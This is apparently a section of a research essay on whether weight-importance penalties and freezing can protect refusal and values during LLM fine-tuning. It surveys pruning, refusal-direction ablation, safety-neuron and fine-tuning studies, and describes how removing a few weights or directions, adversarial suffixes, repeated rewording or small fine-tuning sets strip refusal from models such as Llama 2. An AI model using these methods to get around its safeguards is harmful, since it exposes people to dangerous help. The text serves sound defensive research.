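Recognising birds, playing Breakout and solving school maths problems are skills. Refusing to help a poisoner is different, because a model that can refuse may still help. Whether a penalty that preserves skills will also preserve refusal or honesty depends partly on whether and how they differ from skills.

### Can do and tends to do

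*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Similarly, a skill is something a model can do when it tries, and a disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances, among the things it can do. "Trying" needs a behavioural test for a model. For example, a model is trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when only the wording changes.

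In symbols, with θ for the model's weights:

$$\text{skill} = \max_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\; p_\theta(\text{success}\mid e, x) \qquad\quad \text{disposition} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim C}\; p_\theta(r\mid x)$$

$T$ is a set of problems, $e$ a way of asking that does not give away the answer, $C$ the circumstances and $r$ the response in question. A skill is a maximum over ways of asking, so if fine-tuning spoils nine ways of asking a maths question and leaves a tenth intact, the model can still do the maths. A disposition is an average over the requests the model actually receives, so it can collapse even though the model is still able to refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is one minus the average refusal rate over a list of harmful requests.

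A value is a disposition that guides choices across many situations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) take their definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who described values as standards that guide action and noted that they show most clearly when challenged. The researchers therefore test models with scenarios in which two values call for different actions. A model that tells the truth when nothing depends on it may be honest or may just have no reason to lie, so its answer when the truth would disappoint the user is more informative.

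Skills and dispositions also differ in what counts as too much. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the chance of success on a test item in two ways:

$$P_{\text{skill}} = \sigma\big(a(s-b)\big) \qquad\quad P_{\text{disposition}} = A\,\sigma\big(a(s-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the level of the skill or disposition, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $a$ is its steepness, and $A$ is a constant that brings the peak up to 1. For a skill, success becomes more likely as $s$ rises past the difficulty $b$, and more skill never makes it less likely. For a disposition, success is likely only between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. For example, a model whose caution is below the lower limit explains how to make a poison, and one whose caution is above the upper limit refuses to explain how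 to kill a Python process.

Philosophers have drawn a similar contrast since Aristotle. In Echeñique's summary, he observed that a doctor's knowledge can both cure and kill, whereas virtues of character are dispositions. Deliberate mistakes also separate the two, since giving the wrong dose on purpose doesn't make a doctor less skilled, while lying on purpose does make a person less honest. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, accepts these facts but denies that they make virtue unlike skill in general. On this view, virtue should be compared with being a good doctor, which involves filling a role, rather than with just being skilled at medicine. That comparison suits chat models fairly well, since developers train them to be good assistants and not just capable ones. But it also means that a model can lose its commitment to the role while remaining competent.

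### Masked and lost dispositions

The simplest definition of a disposition is a conditional. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the cases that led many philosophers to reject this definition. A fragile glass in thick packing would not break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility. A live wire attached to a very fast circuit-breaker would go dead on contact. Philosophers call a disposition like the wire's, which vanishes when tested, finkish.

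David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) repaired the definition by basing it on the object's intrinsic properties. An object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if it has an intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. Lewis called this property a causal basis. In a glass, it is something about the microstructure. In a chat model, it is some arrangement of the weights, which a penalty is supposed to keep from changing.

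A jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around refusal, suppresses refusal in the way that packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. It doesn't change the weights, and the model goes back to refusing once the prompt is gone. Fine-tuning does change the weights. It can remove the basis for refusal, or it can leave that basis in place and strengthen something that overrides it. In the second case, a penalty could fail even if it held in place every weight that refusal depended on, because the weights that do the overriding may have had low importance at the anchor.

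*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal states as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Applying the same test to dispositions, a refusal is masked if a prompt restores it and lost if only new training does. Guo and colleagues' result falls between the two. Their model needed training to recover its refusals, but ten safety examples were enough, so much of the basis for refusing had probably survived. One way to check is to give the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model learned as quickly, the fast recovery would not be evidence that anything had survived.

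Lewis suspected that talk of masking was only a choice of wording, since we can equally well say that a packed glass is disposed to break if struck without its packing. The more specific description is a useful warning for developers. Many chat models are disposed to refuse unless someone uses a good jailbreak, and a penalty that worked perfectly would preserve that whole disposition, including the vulnerability to jailbreaks.

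A disposition can also outlast the structure that produces it. Lewis imagined a glass that, if struck, would swap one fragile structure for another and still break. A fine-tuned model could likewise keep refusing by means of different weights, so holding the old weights fixed is at best sufficient to preserve refusal, not necessary, and is sometimes stricter than it needs to be. Lewis also described Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to bother only because of his very big brother's dispositions. If a chat service relies on a separate filter to block harmful replies, the model itself may likewise have no disposition to refuse, in which case a penalty on changing its weights has no such disposition to preserve.

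### Hard cases

Recognising that a request is harmful is a skill, while declining it is a disposition. A model may label a request as dangerous when asked and answer it anyway. The audio models that could still detect harm after fine-tuning seem to have ended up close to this. So does Heimann and Jacob's maths-trained model, it seems, which complied more with requests of all kinds but could still tell harmful from harmless almost as well as before. Importance scores computed on refusals mix skill and disposition, because a weight can affect a refusal by helping to detect the harm or by helping to turn detection into a refusal.

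A model can likewise know an answer without stating it truthfully. If it answers a neutral question correctly but gives a false answer when the user pushes for one, it has the knowledge but lacks the disposition to be truthful. If it gives the same false answer both times, it may be honestly wrong. Benchmarks often don't separate knowledge from disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured models' tendency to answer when they don't know, which they call ultracrepidarianism. They report that including this tendency made a difference when predicting success on tests where the accompanying text does not answer half the questions, so scores on such tests reflect restraint as well as knowledge.

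A model that refuses every request has, by the definition above, a disposition to refuse harmful ones. It does not have the value, because whether a request is harmful makes no difference to its response. The test for trying works here too. A model with the value should switch from answering to refusing if the question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person, but not if the question only becomes more polite.

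Models that behave well only on prompts resembling their training data are harder to classify. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, due to Manley and Wasserman, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of striking. This allows for degrees, so the narrow model has a weak disposition to behave well instead of none. However, it is hard to decide how to count the cases. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Zulu, the strength of its disposition depends on how much weight the tester gives each language. One failure also doesn't rule out a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) points out that most fairly honest people have blind spots. There is therefore no sharp line between a value with gaps and a narrow habit.

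### The argument in four premises

The case for using importance-weighted penalties on values needs four premises:

1. Some set of protected examples, the prompts and responses on which importance is measured, captures the value.
2. Importance measured on those examples finds the weights that carry the value, and stays accurate during training.
3. Those weights can stay where they are while the model learns the new task with the others.
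4. Holding them keeps the behaviour in new situations.

If all four are true, a model can learn a new task under the penalty without losing the value. With a large enough λ, the weights hardly move, so the model keeps every value it had, along with every fault. It is unclear whether a penalty can preserve values selectively while still letting the model learn something. A uniform penalty needs no protected examples, but the more selective the penalty is, the more it depends on them.

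One reason to accept premise 2 is that Fisher information is calculated the same way for refusals as for solutions to equations. The premise would be false if changing weights with low Fisher scores destroyed the model's ability to refuse, or if scores measured at the anchor stopped predicting damage partway through training.

Premise 3 depends on the model having spare capacity, which EWC already assumes for skills. LoRA's success with so few trainable parameters is encouraging. Training on some tasks, such as sorting film reviews, does little harm to refusal even without a penalty. It would count against the premise if every λ large enough to preserve refusals also stopped the model from learning the task. Qi and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, which would predict this outcome for some data.

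Lewis's causal bases give the best argument for premise 4. If one arrangement of weights makes a model refuse both the protected requests and requests that nobody thought of, preserving that arrangement protects both kinds of refusal. The Lithuanian experiment is a precedent among skills, since regularization weighted by importance on general-knowledge questions also preserved school maths. A counterexample would be a model that still refuses the protected requests after training but helps with harmful requests in another language, or in the middle of a long task on a computer, that the original model refused.

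### What examples of refusal leave open

Every importance score depends on the choice of examples, so a mistake in premise 1 affects everything after it. But many different values fit the same examples. A thousand refusals to explain weapons and poisons could come from a model that avoids causing harm or from one that avoids certain topics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says it would be reckless to credit a person with honesty after a series of similar actions without knowing the reasons for them, since the person may deal honestly only from fear of being caught.

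Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models acted as dispatchers who choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with roughly 100 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the researchers then tested cases where the charter and profit favoured different choices, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

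Making 164 of the examples, or 2%, favour the opposing motive was also enough to cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13% and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. Yet in conversation, the altered charter model showed about the same knowledge of the clauses as the unaltered one and endorsed the charter about as often. Protected examples drawn from conversations about values could therefore miss a large change in what a model does.

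A developer could measure importance on the ambiguous examples and then fine-tune the charter model with a penalty. The model's motive could change without changing any of its answers on those examples, in which case a penalty that exactly measured changes in output would be zero. A diagonal penalty might do better by accident, because it penalizes any change to an important weight, including changes that leave the protected answers the same. Baines and colleagues used no penalty, and their setting is a fictional trading world with no harmful requests, so this remains a prediction, though their models would be good for testing it.

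The best argument for premise 1 is that protecting a value is easier than teaching it. An example used for protection only has to activate a value the model already has, without singling it out from all the other values that fit the example. If a model refuses to explain a poison because of a general disposition to avoid harm, the gradients on that request pass through the weights that carry the disposition. Those weights can get high importance scores even though the request alone could never have taught the model to avoid harm. On this view, the examples only need enough variety to reach every part of the value.

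Reaching every part is still hard, and obvious cases are a poor way to do it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $200, only a strong preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $101, a slight preference is enough. A request for nerve gas is like the $200 pot, because models with very different degrees of caution all refuse it. Borderline requests and conflicts between values reveal more about the disposition's strength. When Baines and colleagues varied how much the model had to sacrifice to follow the charter, the model that had seen the 2% of conflicting examples abandoned the charter more often as the sacrifice grew, while the model trained only on ambiguous examples stayed consistent.

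Learning part of their charter also didn't guarantee that a model would follow the rest. In a separate experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the models learned those five fully. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time if it had read about the charter beforehand and 19% if it had not. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. This experiment tested teaching rather than protection, but if the parts of a code are that separate inside a model, importance measured on some of them could fail to protect the others.

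Common sense is an unreliable guide to which examples belong together. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave. They then measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal states when it applied the values was a better predictor, at 0.45, though still well below the ceiling of 0.89. A developer who chooses protected examples by reading a definition of honesty may leave out behaviour that is closely tied to honesty inside the model.

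None of this refutes premise 1 for every value. Premise 1 would be false for a particular value if models that agreed on any protected set a developer could realistically build still differed widely in the conflicts that matter.

### Protecting a faulty value

Even with a perfect set of examples, the penalty protects the model's bad behaviour on them as well as its good behaviour. Maths training made Heimann and Jacob's model refuse fewer harmless prompts, and a penalty that preserved its general tendency to refuse would probably have prevented much of that improvement. Bias is a more serious case. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain gender or age. If its owner measured importance on its past assignments and then fine-tuned it to be fair, the penalty would hinder the correction.

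Adding the right answers to the protected examples can make this worse, because the empirical Fisher gives the most importance to examples the model gets wrong. If the one-weight refusal model wrongly refuses a harmless request 90% of the time, labelling that request "answer" makes the penalty hold the weight to its old, wrong value nine times as strongly as the true Fisher would. Leaving faulty cases out of the protected set avoids this, but it doesn't help if the same weights produce both the faulty and the good refusals.

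It is safer to correct a faulty value before measuring importance, but the developer has to know about the fault. Preserving a fault is less harmful in a skill such as algebra, where the developer only misses an improvement, than in a value, where a preserved bias means the model keeps treating people unfairly. The developer may also take the unchanged behaviour as a sign that the protection worked.

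### Samples of skills

Defenders of the penalties can reply that samples underdetermine skills too. No finite list of sums defines addition, and a model can do well on a reasoning test by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Yet Aljundi and colleagues preserved flower recognition using importance measured on samples of flowers, so underdetermination alone does not make protection impossible.

That answers the objection in principle, but gaps in a value are harder to find and do more harm. A developer who suspects that a model has lost some algebra can write new problems and check the answers. Cases that show whether a model has learned a general aversion to harm or only a list of forbidden topics are rarer, people disagree about the right response to some of them, and others are too dangerous to stage. People also search for gaps in refusal deliberately. A model that gets 1% of maths problems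 wrong still gives its users only 1% wrong answers, but if it answers 1% of harmful requests, someone who rewords a single request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

The reply therefore works best for narrow dispositions, such as refusing to explain how to build weapons, where the cases are similar and a judge can grade them with little effort. It is weakest for honesty, where the most important cases are those in which the model has information that the tester lacks.

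## Whether values sit in different weights from skills

If refusal had its own weights, premises 2 and 3 would be easy to accept. Importance scores would identify those weights, a penalty would keep them from changing, and training on a customer's task could change the rest. But if refusal and arithmetic depend on the same weights, protecting one will restrict changes to the other. Researchers have looked for refusal in individual weights, neurons, layers and directions, and their results seem to conflict.

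### Weights whose removal ends refusal

Some of the best evidence for separate weights comes from pruning, which sets weights to zero to make a network smaller. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied it to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They scored each weight by

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

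which estimates how much the loss on an example would change if the weight $W_{ij}$ became zero. They computed the score twice, once on the model's own refusals of AdvBench requests and once on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, after filtering out anything related to safety.

Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores stopped the smaller model from refusing, but it also cut the model's average accuracy on six tests of reading, science and common sense from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues therefore took the top few percent of weights for refusal and excluded any that were also in the top few percent for ordinary instructions. Removing the remaining refusal weights, between 2% and 3% of all weights, raised the attack success rate to between 70% and 92% and left accuracy at 0.51 to 0.53.

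Guessing would score about 0.38 on these tests, so the model lost between a quarter and a third of its margin over chance, a loss of usefulness that Wei and colleagues describe as mild. Removing fewer weights did less damage to both skills and refusal. After losing 0.86% of its weights, the 7-billion model kept its accuracy of 0.58 and still refused 94% of plain harmful requests. But when the researchers added a string of characters optimised to break refusal, ASR was 97%. The 13-billion model had originally resisted these strings completely, and removing 0.93% of its weights raised its ASR under them to 92%. The weights that serve refusal and little else seem to make it robust to attack, while refusal itself also needs weights that ordinary tasks use.

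Wei and colleagues found a cleaner separation when they removed directions instead of single weights. A weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 parts, each of which contributes to the output along one direction. For each matrix, they found the output directions that mattered most on refusals and kept only the components perpendicular to the directions that mattered on ordinary instructions. Removing at most 6 of the resulting directions, out of 4,096, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR to 71%, with accuracy still at 0.58. The result was weaker in the 13-billion-parameter model, where removals that kept accuracy at 0.60 or above reached an ASR of only 30% to 41%. If refusal separates better by direction than by weight, EWC is poorly suited to protecting it, because EWC's diagonal scores cannot single out a direction spread over many weights.

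None of this shows that refusal is localized differently from a skill. Wei and colleagues did not repeat the subtraction with a skill such as German in place of refusal. If they had, they might also have found a few percent of weights that are necessary for German but hardly used in other tasks.

### Safety neurons and safety layers

Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight, but the word more commonly means a unit inside a layer that combines thousands of inputs into a single number, its activation. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for safety-related neurons of this second kind in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They trained each model to follow instructions, trained it further to prefer harmless answers, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions.

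To test the ranking, they ran the less safe version while copying in the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the safer one at every token. These were 3% to 6% of the neurons counted, and copying them recovered over 90% of the safety gain. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same list of neurons. The test shows that changing these neurons is enough to make a model safer, but not that refusal would end without them.

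Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for other kinds of training. The rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness were highly correlated, while those for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to either. When they copied a helpful Llama-2's activations into about 15,000 shared neurons of the harmless one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. This suggests that values may be separate from some skills but not from each other. It also fits the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Qi and colleagues proposed. The overlap complicates the use of a penalty, because most customers' data teaches a model to be helpful.

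One limitation is that Chen and colleagues used a training method that only rescales activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning changes those weights and might spread the change differently.

A neuron can also respond to harmful requests without contributing to refusal. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to preserve safety during later training by separating safety neurons from those that support the model's general abilities. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), they define safety neurons as those that activate on harmful requests and stay inactive on harmless ones. A neuron could meet that definition just by detecting harm, which is a skill. Detection is also widespread in Llama-2-7B-chat, where Wei and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy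 from each of more than half of the 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. But removing the most accurate heads weakened refusal less than removing the weights chosen by subtraction, when both caused the same loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Removal experiments can overstate or understate a neuron's importance to safety. Setting a neuron to zero gives the rest of the network an input it may never meet in normal use, which can cause damage unrelated to safety. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, therefore replaces each activation with an average value and compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons. It also repeats the search after disabling neurons to find backups that compensate for them, since a neuron can look unnecessary only because another one took over.

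*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the model's ability to distinguish malicious from normal requests to a few consecutive middle layers. According to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), the method first compares the model's internal states on harmful and ordinary prompts to find the layers where they begin to diverge. It then scales the weights of candidate layers and uses the change in over-refusal to set the boundaries of the safety layers. *Panacea* (2025) compares several such studies. Most find that the early and middle layers of Llama-2-7B matter most for safety, although one ranks later layers above early ones. In another study, disabling the first ten layers almost completely broke the model's safety. But disabling those layers probably damages much else too, so this is weak evidence that they are specific to safety.

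### Refusal directions in the internal state

At each layer a language model stores its internal state for a token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the list. One common way to find a candidate refusal direction is to subtract the average state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If $r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then replacing the state $h$ with

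$$h' = h - (r^{\top}h)\,r$$

removes whatever the state contained along $r$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) isolated such a direction. According to *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because intervening on the direction can both stop refusal and cause it. The direction is also closer to a disposition to refuse than to the detection of harm, since adding it makes models refuse even when there is no harm to detect.

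Pan and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Ponkshe and colleagues, later found that several directions govern safety, and that refusal rates drop when a prompt avoids the tokens that activate them. If several directions can each trigger refusal, mixtures of them may do so too. When every mixture with positive amounts works, the directions form a cone, and there is no single refusal direction to protect. The single-direction result does not rule out multiple directions, because removing one might still stop most refusals if the others usually depend on it.

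Even if refusal depended on a single direction in the model's internal state, a penalty on weights would have to cover a great many of them. Every layer adds to that state, and in Llama-2-7B the matrices that do so contain about two billion weights, any of which can add to or subtract from the refusal direction. The sensitivity to refusal could then be spread thinly across these weights, as in the rotated two-weight example.

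### A penalty on leaving the alignment direction

Another way to look for refusal is to compare a model before and after its safety training. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and called the result the alignment direction, $d$. They then moved the chat model's weights different distances along $d$ and along directions produced by harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2 stayed safe about 13 times as far along $d$ as along the harmful directions. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in one direction and steep in others.

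AsFT, their fine-tuning method, uses this shape as a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_{\perp}\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change to the weights, and $C_{\perp}$ keeps only the part of it perpendicular to $d$. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples of news classification, 10% of which they replaced with harmful ones. The share of unsafe answers afterwards was 17.6% without the penalty and 4.0% with it, and task accuracy was 84.3% in both cases. With GSM8K maths problems as the task, the unsafe share was 56.0% without the penalty and 14.4% with it, and maths accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty. On news data with no harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers only 2.4% of the time even without the penalty.

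Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite constraint, which penalises movement along $d$, and it did not reduce unsafe answers at any strength. The simpler explanation is that the harmful updates were almost exactly perpendicular to $d$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, so the penalty barely restricted them. Yang and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the direction matters. If $d$ is a single direction among billions, penalising all movement perpendicular to it is nearly the same as penalising distance from the anchor uniformly. They compared AsFT with six other methods but not with a uniform penalty, so its success may owe more to keeping the weights close to the anchor than to the choice of $d$.

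Moving along the alignment direction can't be safe at every distance either, because subtracting all of $d$ from the chat model gives back the base model, which has had no safety training. If the penalty leaves $d$ free, fine-tuning could in principle return the model to that point without incurring any penalty. The measured updates did not move the model in that direction, which may be why this gap in the penalty did little harm in these tests.

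### Projecting new learning onto the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested more directly whether the changes made by safety training occupy a space of their own. They used base and chat versions of Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the chat and base versions and split it into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change lay along each. If $U_k$ holds the top $k$ directions, then

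$$P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$$

projects any later update onto them. The researchers fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 maths problems to get a useful update, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers to get a harmful one. They kept only the part of each update inside the top directions and tested the resulting model. If those directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have depended on them far more than the useful one.

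One control chose the same number of directions at random from the same decomposition, and the other took directions from a random matrix. All three choices of directions retained about the same share of an update's squared size, so the comparison was not simply between large and small changes. The team measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

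The table below uses their scores to calculate how much of each update's full effect remained when they kept only the top quarter of directions. For example, harmful training raised Llama-2 7B's harm score from 1.74 to 3.41. With only the top quarter of directions, the score rose to 2.34, so 36% of the increase remained.

| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random choice | Harm gain, top directions | Harm gain, random choice |
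|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The top directions amplified harmful learning in all five models and useful learning in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training along these directions has a large effect, whatever it teaches. That seems right, but in the last three rows the advantage over the random choice is clearly larger for harm than for maths. The maths shares are rough, because one point of accuracy changes the share by 10 percentage points in the Llama-2 row and 14 in the Qwen 7B row. Even so, the directions may affect safety more than maths without being specific to safety.

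Next they mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data, trained on the mixture, and removed the part of the update inside the top directions. Harm and maths performance declined together, whereas a successful method would have removed the harm and preserved the maths. Removing the top directions reduced maths performance more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm by about the same amount.

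Ponkshe and colleagues also asked whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. They compared the main directions of pairs of updates using

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of each update, and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of their product. The measure is 1 when one set of directions lies entirely within the other and 0 when the two are perpendicular. For random directions it averages the larger $k$ divided by the size of the space. For example, two planes in a 100-dimensional space that share one direction, and are otherwise perpendicular, have an overlap of 0.5, compared with 0.02 by chance.

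If safety had its own space in the weights, the main directions of the safety and harmful updates should overlap more than those of any other pair, because the two kinds of training push refusal in opposite ways. This did not happen in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. Internal states followed a similar pattern, and those produced by two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those produced by a set of maths problems.

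The result also held in a Llama-3.2 1B model that the researchers had trained for safety with a different method, and in a Qwen model when they projected one layer at a time. General knowledge stayed level and over-refusal stayed low throughout, so neither explains the changes in harm.

### Weights that refusal needs but shares

These results conflict less than they seem to. Removing a weight shows whether refusal needs it, but not whether anything else does. Wei and colleagues' first attempt destroyed the model's skills along with its refusals, which shows that skills depend on many of the same weights. Only the weights left after subtracting those important to skills come close to serving refusal alone, and even they contributed to some skills.

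The studies also differed in how they chose directions. Wei and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, chose them by their effect on refusals in a finished model, while Ponkshe and colleagues ranked them by how far training had moved the weights. Chat training also teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so the part that governs refusal might be small and low in the ranking. To guard against this, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models on safe answers alone, but that training was weak. Their version of Llama-2 7B still had a harm score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version, so it may have had little refusal behavior to locate.

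A direction of change also differs from a set of weights, and two measures of direction can disagree. Suppose two updates are the matrices $uv_1^{\top}$ and $uv_2^{\top}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular. The updates respond to different inputs, so their cosine similarity is zero, but both write along $u$, so their overlap by Ponkshe and colleagues' measure is 1. Yang and colleagues can therefore find harmful updates perpendicular to the alignment direction while Ponkshe and colleagues find more overlap than chance between the spaces the two write to.

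Ponkshe and colleagues accept the single-direction experiments, but think a direction can control refusal in one fixed model without being a stable, model-wide location for safety that survives further training. Importance weights also come from one fixed model, and the penalty relies on them throughout later training.

A penalty can still work when tasks share weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' scrambled-digit tasks shared weights near the output, and EWC still preserved them. For a penalty to work, there must be a way to learn the new task without changing what the shared weights do for the old one. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the update after training, which is a harsher test because training can't then search for such a solution. Their result still suggests that the trade-off between safety and learning will often be steep.

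### Freezing the refusal weights

A more decisive experiment is one that Wei and colleagues ran at the end of their study. They froze the weights with the highest refusal scores in Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned the rest on small samples from Alpaca, and measured ASR on 100 AdvBench requests:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
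| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped somewhat against ten examples and hardly at all against fifty. The frozen sets are far larger than the 3% of weights whose removal ended refusal. Even the smallest set should contain nearly all of that 3%, which came from the top 4% to 8% of refusal scores. So the model stopped refusing even though the weights that refusal needed had not changed.

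Freezing weights is the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, so a penalty confined to these weights can't be expected to do better, however large λ is. Finding and freezing the weights that carry refusal was not enough to keep the behaviour even on familiar requests, let alone new ones. Ponkshe and colleagues also cite Poppi and colleagues, who identified safety-related parameters in multilingual models and found that freezing them did not keep the models safe.

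The result is more worrying because Wei and colleagues report training on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset. Harmful examples would have trained the model directly against refusal, and we could have learned little about ordinary customers from a failure. But the damage is surprisingly large for Alpaca. Qi and colleagues found far less after a full pass over it with the same model, although they counted only the most harmful replies, while Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase. Guo and colleagues' run on 100 Alpaca examples shows that damage on this scale is possible. Still, Wei and colleagues say that they followed Qi and colleagues' set-up, which included attacks with as few as ten harmful examples, so a replication with published data would be valuable.

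Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old refusal mechanism. A small example shows how this could happen and why the choice of importance score matters. Suppose a model refuses with probability

$$p = \sigma(2w_1 - w_2)$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier, $w_1 = 1$ carries the signal that a request is harmful, and $w_2 = 0$ could carry a push to be helpful but does not yet. The model refuses 88% of the time. Setting $w_1$ to zero cuts this to 50%, while setting $w_2$ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. A score based on removal therefore gives $w_2$ no importance. If training then raises $w_2$ to 4, refusals fall to 12% with $w_1$ frozen throughout.

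Wei and colleagues' scores miss $w_2$ because they multiply by the size of the weight. The Fisher information instead measures how strongly refusal responds when a weight moves, and in this example it is 0.42 for $w_1$ and 0.105 for $w_2$. EWC would therefore resist the change to $w_2$, though less strongly than a change to $w_1$. The freezing experiment thus rules out protecting only the weights that refusal already uses, but not a penalty that also covers weights that could interfere with refusal.

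But the Fisher can miss a new pathway too. If $w_2$ is replaced with the product of two weights, each starting at 0.01, changing either one alone has almost no effect on refusal, and the Fisher information of each is about 0.00001. Raising both to 2 cuts refusals to 12%, as before, but at λ = 1 the EWC penalty is about 0.00004, compared with 0.84 for the single weight. No score based on small changes around the anchor would flag this pathway in advance.

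It is unclear which case is closer to what happens in a language model. The two-weight pathway would be slow to start, because its gradients on the new task are small for the same reason its Fisher scores are. Wei and colleagues' model lost much of its refusal after training on only ten examples, which fits a simpler override that the Fisher could detect. An override would also leave the old refusal weights in place, which may be one reason Guo and colleagues could restore refusal with ten safety examples.

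According to Ponkshe and colleagues, however, freezing the gradients of a model's safety layers has prevented fine-tuning from undoing its safety. Freezing a layer fixes all its weights, including small ones that a removal score would ignore, so no override can form there, although one could still form in a later layer. A useful experiment would freeze equal numbers of weights chosen by removal score, by Fisher score and by layer, then train each version on the same harmless data until all had learned the task equally well. Wei and colleagues' freezing results don't include task accuracy, so they don't show how much the frozen models could still learn.

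## Whether values are stored in a different form from skills

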